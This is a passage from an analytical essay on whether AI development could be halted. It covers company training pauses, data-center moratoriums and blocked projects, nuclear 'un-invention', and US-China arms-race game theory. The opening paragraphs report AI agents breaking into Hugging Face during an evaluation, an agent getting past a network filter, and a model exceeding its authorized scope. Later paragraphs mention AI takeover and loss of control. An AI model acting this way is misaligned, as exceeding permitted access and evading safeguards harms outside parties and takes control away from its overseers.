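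The companies have also stopped work themselves. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. A week later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

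A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools. It would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

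Anthropic stopped a narrower set of activities. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

A company can stop some of its work while its rivals carry on, as OpenAI did when it gave up training time and a product launch. But a company has good commercial reasons to fix a product that breaks into other people's computers, and the August pauses ended within weeks. They didn't stop the industry either. Most of the twelve models that Amar Ujala counted in the six weeks before 18 November came after OpenAI's second pause had begun.

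Such pauses tend to be short and partial because companies compete with each other. That isn't a reason to expect a law to fail, since a rule that binds every company in a country takes away the advantage of ignoring it. A national law can't solve the separate problem of rivals in other countries.

### Money already spent

Economists call money that cannot be recovered a sunk cost, and it is not a reason to continue a project. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data center and needs another $4 billion to finish it. The company should finish only if the building would earn more than $4 billion after running costs, and this would be equally true if it had spent $1 billion so far.

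Past spending does leave useful things behind, though. Finishing a half-built data center costs less than building a new one. Once it is running, the owner will want to keep it on as long as customers pay more than the electricity, staff and upkeep cost, even if it never earns back the price of construction. Past investment is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that companies will give up the systems they have. It is a much weaker argument against a halt, because the next generation of models requires new money.

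Past spending also creates people with something to lose from a halt. Lenders want their loans repaid, landlords want their rent, and a manager who approved a project may keep funding it to avoid admitting a mistake. They will fight a halt harder than people who never invested. A government could compensate or overrule some of them, as governments do with other owners, but explaining sunk costs to them is unlikely to make them give in.

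The industry mostly lost politically in November 2026. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, according to AdImpact figures in the Associated Press report. Democrats, many of whom were attacking the facilities, outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that voters rejected industry-backed candidates.

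Influence seems to work better on details that few voters follow. Arizona's budget suspended tax exemptions for data center developers for three years. Attorney General Kris Mayes said in an interview for *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027* (Boan, 2026) that the state agency in charge approved 107 applications for the exemptions before the suspension took effect. Announcing a restriction in advance is likely to cause this kind of rush.

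### New capital, permits and electricity

The build-out is so large that it needs constant help from outsiders, which makes it easier to obstruct than its size suggests. Companies need lenders, local government approval, state environmental permits and usually a connection to the power grid. Because a developer needs all of these, one refusal may be enough to block a project.

Some developers try to avoid the grid by generating power on site, mostly from gas, as Tom's Hardware describes in *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). But they then need air pollution permits, which a state can also withhold. Long construction times give opponents more time to organize and lenders more time to change their minds. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, a column against moratoriums, Lacalle (2026) says a 100-megawatt facility takes around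 24 months to build in the United States and less than 12 in China.

Local opposition doesn't always stop a data center. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion project, but construction began weeks later. Developers have started to sue over blocked projects and have won some early victories, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Moody's considered semiconductor shortages a more acute near-term constraint than local opposition.

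### State moratoriums

Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on new data centers, blocking those over 20 megawatts until late 2027, but the governor vetoed it. The state came "within one House vote" of a ban, according to *Q1 2026* (2026), a report by Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers and is a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs. Legislators in 14 states introduced statewide moratoriums in the first quarter of 2026, with both parties involved.

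New York was the first to pause new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. Some local governments have acted before anyone proposed a specific project. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031.

Texas is the most important case because so much of the construction is planned there. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had called the state the "epicenter of AI development", paused new grid connections for data centers in August and ordered an audit of the projects. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving their permits. Lacalle estimates that the pause puts almost 20 percent of the American data center pipeline at risk of delay.

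In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through despite the pause, according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story republished by La Nación. The regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. By 17 November it had resumed normal reviews, because Abbott's office had told it that the grid operator had finished collecting information about effects on communities. The operator still planned to present its full findings on 10 December. Soon after the pause ended, SpaceX received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

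The environmental pause lasted about eight weeks. It shows that even a governor who had courted the industry could stop its paperwork quickly, and his administration could restart it just as quickly.

### The November elections

Abbott lost his race on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. Democrats also won both chambers of Congress. Data Center Watch examined 34 winning governors for the Associated Press report and found that 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 local referendums where counting was complete.

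Most voters agree with these restrictions, but data centers didn't decide most votes. In the AP Voter Poll, about three-quarters opposed a new data center in their community, but only about a quarter called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress, far fewer than for corruption or the cost of living. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis finding that Congress's strongest supporters of data centers were the most likely to lose their seats. This is weak evidence that their support caused the losses, because Republicans did terribly overall and the party's president champions the industry.

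In an ABC News survey reported by American Journal News, 72 percent opposed building data centers in their own communities and 66 percent opposed building more anywhere in the United States. The small gap suggests that most local opponents don't simply want the facilities built elsewhere. They don't necessarily want to end AI, though, since their complaints are often about electricity bills, water and noise, which a better-designed data center could partly fix.

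Support for a national moratorium has grown too. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would freeze construction of new data centers and expansion of existing ones. In June, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) reported that Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had backed the idea. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support for it in Congress. On 17 November, additional leading and incoming House Democrats called for a moratorium, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (News From The States, 2026).

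A federal law is still unlikely soon. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto. Narrower bills would keep data centers off federal land, which the administration wants to use partly to get around state and local opposition.

The states can move sooner. Keisha Lance Bottoms, the incoming governor of Georgia, said she would immediately sign an executive order to pause data center construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. In Texas, one investment adviser told CBS that Hinojosa only had to keep Abbott's moratorium in place. Two weeks later the state resumed issuing air permits for data centers, which ended the environmental part of the moratorium, so she may have to impose that part again in January. Analysts at TD Cowen,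 an investment bank, thought the new permits would strengthen demands for her to take a firm stand, according to CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*.

### Three counts of blocked projects

Data Center Watch and Heatmap, a news organization with its own research service, publish the best-known counts of what local opposition has achieved. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 stopped projects between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives their value as $64 billion. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) includes Heatmap's figures for 2025.

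| Count and period | What it includes | Projects | Planned investment | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Data Center Watch, January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch, April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Heatmap, 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Below $130 billion | Gizmodo, Heatmap News |
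| Heatmap, January to September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion | Heatmap News |
| Relae, July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

Heatmap's 2026 total of $260 billion covers nine months, and Data Center Watch's total of $198 billion covers six. About half of Heatmap's total came in the third quarter, which leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year. Data Center Watch's total for the same months should be higher because it includes projects that opponents only delayed, while Heatmap counts cancellations.

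Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and delays can't explain the difference, since both count projects that stopped. Heatmap includes cancellations that came after sustained local opposition, so it may count some projects that ended mainly for other reasons, such as a loan falling through. Relae attributes all 16 of its cases to community opposition. Local governments formally rejected seven of those projects and stopped four with zoning bans, but developers withdrew the other five, and their real reasons are hard to know.

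The values are also uncertain. Heatmap says only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment, so its total is probably too low. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that the total also leaves out some of the projects that state moratoriums have stalled in Texas and New York. All three counts support the conclusion that opposition has become much more effective since 2025, but none is precise enough to show exactly how much more.

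### Blocked billions and AI progress

Lichtenberg calculates from these figures that blocked projects represent between 8 and 20 percent of the industry's capital expenditure in a single year. The same calculation with Heatmap's numbers gives about a third. AI progress has not necessarily slowed by either amount.

A project's announced value covers everything the developer plans to spend, often over several years. A $20 billion campus that took five years to build, for example, would account for about $4 billion of spending a year, so comparing the full $20 billion with one year's total would exaggerate the annual loss fivefold. If the developer finds another site and starts a year late, it has lost a year on one campus. If the second town also refuses, a tracker of blocked projects may count the same planned computing twice.

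The new site might also be abroad, like Google's data center in Andhra Pradesh. The two parts of the fraction also differ in scope, since the trackers count American proposals from any developer, while Moody's forecast covers six companies' spending worldwide.

Measuring power instead of dollars avoids some of these problems. The 25 projects that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo. That is about 4 percent of the 106 gigawatts that the research firm BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need by 2035. But developers can replace canceled capacity elsewhere, too.

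Even when companies really lose computing power, progress doesn't slow in proportion, because better methods make up for part of the loss. If those methods bring a threefold gain each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, losing a fifth of all compute would set developers back by about two and a half months. This figure is only an illustration, because developers also need compute to find better methods, so a shortage could slow that work too.

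The counts may also understate the opposition's effect, since they leave out projects that developers never proposed because a county had already banned them. If enough states closed to data centers at once, companies would run out of convenient places to move to, and each refusal would delay them longer than the last. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by the Associated Press expect state rules to split the country into areas that are open to data centers and areas that are not. That would seriously hinder construction, but it wouldn't stop AI development, because companies could keep training models in the data centers they have.

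### If the money ran out

On the Thursday after the election, the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, fell to 11 percent below its all-time high because investors worried that higher borrowing costs would slow data center construction. The drop was far from a crash, but it raises the possibility that investors could stop AI development, which protesters haven't done.

A crash would stop new construction first, because building needs new money every month. Developers that spend more than they earn would have to cut their largest training runs or find a buyer. Companies that borrowed heavily to rent out computing would be in trouble if their customers couldn't pay. Firms with large profits from advertising or ordinary software could carry on longer, and might buy weaker competitors cheaply.

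Much else would survive. Data centers already in operation would stay open as long as customers covered the running costs, though some might close because their biggest customers had failed. Bankruptcy doesn't delete model weights, and creditors would have good reason to sell them. Open-weight models would stay on the computers of everyone who had downloaded them. Researchers who lost their jobs would keep their skills, at least at first, and cheap secondhand chips could help universities, governments or new companies continue the work.

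A crash would therefore slow AI development without ending or reversing it. People could still use better methods and existing chips to make models more capable, and investors could return once prices had fallen far enough.

A sudden collapse would also hurt people outside the industry, which revives the fear that governments wouldn't dare allow it. Economists are calmer about a gradual slowdown. Oxford Economics, an advisory firm quoted by CBS News, thinks slower construction "wouldn't necessarily be a bad outcome" for the economy in the medium to long term. Stephen Dover, chief market strategist at the investment company Franklin Templeton, thinks it could prevent some wasteful investment. Both were discussing delays to future projects, so their views offer little reassurance about a sudden collapse. But they do weaken the argument that the economy makes any restriction impossible, since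 a government could slow new construction over several years without causing a crash.

A slump in investment would leave the industry with less money for lobbying, but it might also quiet the opposition, because many people object only when someone wants to build a data center near them. Governments could be tempted to rescue the companies, especially if they feared a foreign rival would get ahead. The slump would become a halt only if governments passed a law before investors regained their confidence.

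## The nuclear comparison: whether AI can be un-invented

Even if governments passed such a law, people would still know how to build AI. Many commentators think this makes any ban futile in the long run, and their usual example is the atomic bomb. Physicists worked out how to make one in the 1940s, and the general principles have been in print for decades. A country that dismantled its last warhead could build another, so the world can manage nuclear weapons but can't return to a time before them. A group of prominent American defense scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons with that of fire and concluded, "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished."

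AI looks even harder to un-invent than nuclear weapons, because anyone can copy an open-weight model, which isn't possible with a warhead. Dally made this argument when he told senators that the genie was out of the bottle. Leach found that participants in those hearings portrayed rival ways of governing AI as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

The argument works only if the knowledge lasts and the people who have it can act on it. The nuclear example supports both conditions less than it appears to.

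### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the most general version of the argument, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

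Bostrom reasons that funding decisions change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually arrive. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or instruments and general understanding may improve until the direct route takes only a tiny effort. This is a serious problem for a ban on advanced AI that leaves the rest of science running. Engineers would keep making faster chips for other purposes, mathematicians and neuroscientists would keep learning about intelligence, and eventually a small group might be able to build what had once taken a giant company.

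But the conjecture sets no timeline. It is compatible with a ban that delays superintelligence by 200 years, which most supporters of a ban would gladly accept. Bostrom also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

He allows that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though other research continued. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so citing the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail assumes the conclusion. The conjecture also would not apply if all development efforts ceased, which is roughly what Kaczynski wanted.

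The conjecture also does not rule out people losing a capability they already have. Bostrom thinks technology has accumulated over history as a whole, but he accepts that entire regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods.

### Tacit knowledge in the weapons laboratories

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argue that people could lose the ability to make even nuclear weapons. They claim that if design stopped and nobody passed on the designers' skills, the world would have un-invented the bomb in an "important (though qualified) sense".

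MacKenzie and Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle, with explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. Once explicit knowledge has spread widely, only a social catastrophe could destroy it. Tacit skills fade without practice and are lost when the last person who has them dies. Anyone who wanted to recover them would have to learn by trial and error, which might be no easier than the first time. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that weapons designers' skills might vanish after a gap of about two generations.

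Between 1989 and 1991, the researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mainly Los Alamos and Livermore in the United States. Some had designed weapons and others were experts on the computer models. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, but these included how designers work and what they need to know. MacKenzie (1996) lists most of the interviewees in *Knowing Machines*, a book that reprints the study.

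By then designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they didn't fully trust them. One said the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured explosive power. They relied on judgment for the rest, and they learned it by working beside older designers and seeing how tests turned out. One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer who already knew the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Factory workers also had to learn from experience, because no specification was ever complete.

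These people had a motive to say so, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a ban is dangerous if judgment depends on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but note that the minority who favored a ban didn't deny that judgment mattered. Neither did the computing experts, who might have wanted to argue that their programs were enough.

The history of the bomb partly supports them. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would run Los Alamos, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, in large part because practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed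 to invent it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos and hoped to avoid repeating the work done there, but it took five years. Planners had expected its atomic research staff to number fewer than 400, but it passed 5,000.

Iraq later bought much of its equipment and software abroad, but it still had no finished design by 1991, partly because it was short of skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also set its program back.

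These comparisons don't isolate skill very well. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, and some had less money or urgency than the Americans. Livermore looks like a cleaner case because it had American nuclear material and access to Los Alamos documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, still failed, but it had deliberately tried something different from Los Alamos. The other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against their view.

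Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment that looks like a counterexample. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources, and they did. However, they didn't have to build the bomb, which is where the Soviet and British teams had lost much of their time.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to this argument. Anyone who started again would know that a bomb is possible, which the first designers didn't. Engineers in nuclear power stations would have kept some of the relevant skills, and a group that only wanted a crude device might find a shortcut. They therefore claim only that the need for tacit knowledge would slow rebuilding and might give other countries time to notice. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on the same research, they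 say that making disarmament permanent is ultimately a political problem. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also treats the decay of skills as one part of a larger job, which includes dismantling the institutions that support the weapons and changing what the weapons mean to people.

Skills can fade in less than two generations. The United States voluntarily stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years from 1958. Some senior designers left, and younger ones began to trust the computer programs. A test after the pause showed that some weapons deteriorated with age much more than expected.

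A government can prevent much of this decay. After the United States gave up full nuclear tests, its laboratories got new experimental facilities and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, these helped the laboratories recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. Un-invention therefore requires the people in charge to let the skills fade, as well as end testing or production.

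### What would survive a shutdown

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, which its engineers still had to build, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model. Training the model may have taken a great deal of tacit skill, but running it takes very little. Warheads also age, and the people who maintain them have to judge whether replacement parts are close enough to the originals, while a model file can be copied exactly.

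MacKenzie and Spinardi's distinction therefore applies differently to different parts of AI. The table assumes that the companies shut down and that nobody confiscates private computers.

| Capability | Soon after the shutdown | After two generations without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model | Survives wherever someone has a copy and a suitable computer | Survives if people keep copying the file and can still run the old software |
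| Adapting an open-weight model to new tasks | Survives, because it takes far less compute than training from scratch | People could probably relearn it from published code |
| Running a closed frontier model | Survives only if the company, a government or a thief keeps the weights | The same |
| Training a small model | Survives | People could probably relearn it from textbooks |
| Training a new frontier model | Stops until someone assembles enough chips and a team | Someone would have to rebuild the skills as well as the equipment |
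| Making advanced chips | Survives if the factories stay open | Someone would have to rebuild the industry |

The first four rows support the claim that AI can't be un-invented, and the last two support MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Papers describe training methods that worked, but they are less helpful when a run on thousands of chips starts going wrong weeks into training and the team must decide whether to stop, return to an earlier checkpoint or carry on. Very few people have made that decision at the largest scale. Chip-making also depends on long practice, and Scher and colleagues thought that rebuilding a scrapped chip industry might take a decade or more.

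This is still an inference from nuclear weapons, and there are good reasons to think AI skills would last better. Engineers can practice on small models, which are cheap to train, whereas weapons designers needed a nuclear explosion to find out if a design worked. Program code also records a method more completely than a blueprint does. Unlike weapons designers, AI engineers would also leave behind some models that can write and explain code. A beginner could learn from these models some of what retired engineers knew, so part of the skill would survive in a file that anyone could copy.

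Surviving copies are a serious problem for anyone who wants to get rid of today's AI, since someone could restore a model from a single forgotten hard drive. People who mainly fear superintelligence have less reason to worry about copies if the halt comes before anyone trains a superintelligent model, because there would be no such model to copy.

### Chips, companies and everyday uses

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful, even though critics often dismiss it because the technologies are so different. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for thinking about dangerous rivalries, failed policies serve as warnings, and the bold plans of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold plans now. These uses don't depend on AI being much like a bomb, and they don't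 support the claim that AI must be here to stay because nuclear weapons are.

The most important difference for un-invention is between software and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Fissile material is physical and hard to make, so governments can restrict it even though the physics is public. Several works in the review propose restricting advanced chips in the same way, because chips are also physical and only a few companies can make them. Hatz, citing Sastry and colleagues, notes that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Control over chips could therefore make it very hard to train a new frontier model while doing little about models people already have.

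Governments built the first atomic bombs, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. Researchers usually count this as a difficulty, because there are more organizations to control and no single authority over them. However, it could also make skills fade faster after a ban on AI. While the American government could pay its weapons scientists indefinitely, a company can't afford to keep thousands of engineers in practice for work it isn't allowed to sell. But some governments might be tempted to hire those engineers themselves.

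Nuclear weapons also have a single purpose, and most people would never notice if they disappeared. AI has uses across the economy, so many people would want to keep it. Its wide use also makes the skills harder to lose. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought some bomb-making skills would survive in the nuclear power industry. The equivalent skills for AI would survive across much of the computer industry. Even under MIRI's draft treaty, engineers maintaining the permitted systems would keep practising some of the skills they would need to violate the treaty.

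### A ban that lasts for years

The problems a long ban would have to deal with depend partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones and how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was around six months behind. This is a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models, though some Chinese models are closed and some open ones come from elsewhere. If six months is about right, a ban that began today would leave the public with models about as good as the best closed ones of half a year ago.

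The gap would matter little once the ban took effect and everyone obeyed it, because nobody would be training better models. It matters more before the ban, because each month of delay lets developers publish stronger models that no later law can reliably get back. A government that wasn't ready to stop training could still limit this by restricting the release of weights.

Training a model of a given ability would take less compute each year, which would be a problem throughout the ban. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement per year. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the compute their treaty allows, so at that rate developers could legally train its equivalent after about 15 months. After ten years, training it would take about 1/59,000 of the original compute.

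Ten years is much too far to extend that trend with any confidence, though. The estimate comes from a period when companies paid many researchers to look for better methods and gave them huge computers to test their ideas. A ban would take away much of the money and most of the large experiments, so progress would probably slow. How much it slowed would depend on how many people carried on, openly or in secret, which is the same condition Bostrom put into his conjecture. A ban that limits the size of training runs but leaves research alone would have to keep lowering its limit.

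Secrecy would not reliably contain any research that continued. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

Forgetting is much slower than either of these processes. An engineer who is 30 in 2026 will be 65 in 2061, and could spend much of that time teaching other people. A ban would therefore have to rely almost entirely on enforcement for its first few decades, and so would a revolt, even one that shut every AI company in a week.

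## The arms race argument and proposals for an agreed halt

A country can usually enforce a halt only within its own borders. According to the arms race argument, if the United States shut down its AI companies, whether by law or because a revolt forced it to, Chinese companies would carry on. The country that stopped would lose its lead and might end up at the mercy of a rival with much better AI. Both governments can foresee this, so neither stops, even if both would prefer that nobody build the most dangerous systems.

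Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the assumptions that must hold for the arms race argument to justify racing. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing assume that someone could build AGI soon, and that whoever controlled it alone would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other country. They also assume that their nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be.

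The argument is stronger if AI can speed up AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that America has a six-month lead, which would matter little in most industries but could matter a great deal if each generation of models helped to build the next one faster. Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases, so delay would do harm. They also think safety researchers learn more from capable models than from weak ones, so a pause would hold up their work.

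American policymakers have accepted much of the arms race argument. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan.

### Why a revolution in one country is the hardest case

A legislature can make a halt conditional by passing a law that takes effect only when China passes a similar one, or that lapses if inspectors find a secret project. Revolutionaries who want to smash the data centers can't offer that bargain, and once the machines are gone they have nothing left to trade for Chinese restraint.

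Revolts would also damage the institutions needed for an agreement. Somebody has to negotiate, admit inspectors and convince the other side that the policy will outlast the current leadership. A regime that took power in an uprising would struggle to do any of this, particularly while it was still fighting opponents at home. Engineers could emigrate with their skills in the meantime. A rival government frightened by the revolt could respond by policing its own protesters more tightly and building more data centers.

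Simultaneous revolutions would avoid the problem, which is partly why Kaczynski insisted on a worldwide one. But opponents of AI can organize far more easily in the United States than in China, so a revolt in only one of the two countries is much more likely.

The rival might gain less than it hopes, though, because followers depend partly on leaders. A follower can train its own model on a better model's outputs, a technique called distillation, or steal the better model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both as reasons catching up may be easier than pushing ahead. If the leading companies disappeared, their rivals would lose this help and might slow down. They could still overtake a country that had stopped completely, but not as soon as a six-month gap suggests.

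### A two-country example

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stop or race. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives the American payoff first.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If China stops, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is one point better either way, so it doesn't matter how likely China is to stop. If that probability is *p*, the average American payoffs are:

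- Stopping: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- Racing: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

China faces the same numbers. Both countries race and get 2, although they could have had 3.

If the side that races alone is also in danger, because it might lose control of an AI it built in a hurry, then racing alone is worse for it than a halt by both sides.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US stops** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
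| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The averages become:

- Stopping: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Stopping does at least as well as racing when 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which is true when *p* is at least 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, both choices average 2.5. If the United States is 80 percent sure that China will stop, stopping averages 3.4 and racing 2.8.

In this second game, two governments that both want to stop can still end up racing if neither trusts the other. But an inspector's report that raises American confidence from 40 to 60 percent changes America's best choice from racing to stopping. The same report would make no difference in the first game, where a treaty needs a penalty as well as inspections. If sanctions reduced a lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, stopping would again be the better choice once confidence passed 50 percent.

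The payoffs are invented, and changing them moves the 50 percent threshold. If stopping alone were worth 0, because the winner would dominate the loser completely, the United States would have to be two-thirds sure that China would also stop for stopping to be the better choice.

The two governments might have different payoffs. If Washington has the first set, it races whatever China does. A Chinese government with the second set can foresee this and races too, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. A treaty therefore depends on persuading the more competitive government.

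### Which game fits

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' view with a table much like the first one. They then argue that a race is far more dangerous than racers admit, and cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. This change alone doesn't remove the dilemma, because in the revised table a country still does better by racing whatever its rival does. Their case against racing also depends on the claims that winning is worth less than racers think and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

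They have good reasons to think that a race is dangerous. They list five routes to catastrophe: an AI with the wrong goals takes over, its owners misuse it, a frightened rival starts a preventive war, societies collapse under repeated disruption, or people gradually hand over power to machines. Making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Discovering that a model is dangerous does little good if competition prevents its owner from stopping.

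Their doubts about the prize are more speculative. A country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and such a lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models. AI companies' security is generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only the top level would stop a determined state. A losing country might also turn to sabotage. If a small lead gives the winner little power, falling slightly behind does the loser little harm, so both reasons for racing become weaker.

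The paper doesn't argue for a halt, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use "racing" to mean letting the wish to be first drive policy. A country could stop racing in this sense and still build better models every year, only more carefully, so someone could accept their whole argument and still oppose the treaty MIRI wants.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the same problem as one of international relations. They warn that the United States could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that humans could lose control of the resulting AI. Governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two rivals might each expect to win a war. AI might also help one side find the submarines and mobile launchers that guarantee the other's nuclear retaliation. Even an unjustified fear of this could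 make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If he is right, stopping alone is less terrible than the tables suggest, because a country with secure nuclear weapons is very hard to dominate. Raising the value of stopping alone from 1 to 1.5 in the second game would lower the threshold for stopping from one half to one third.

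The second game also applies only if the leader's own AI is a real danger to the leader. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers gave at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is a reason for serious concern, but a government could still easily believe that it could keep control of its AI.

It is also unclear how hard China is trying to win. Rendall and colleagues write that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, American policy could create the race it is meant to win. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These views are compatible, since a country can try to keep up without putting all its effort into superintelligence.

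The first game probably fits ordinary progress in AI. A better coding assistant or military planner is useful to its owner and poses little danger to them. The second game fits superintelligence, if MIRI is right about how hard it would be to control. A halt is difficult to arrange because governments would have to agree to it while most of the AI progress they can see still looks like the first game.

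### The nuclear record

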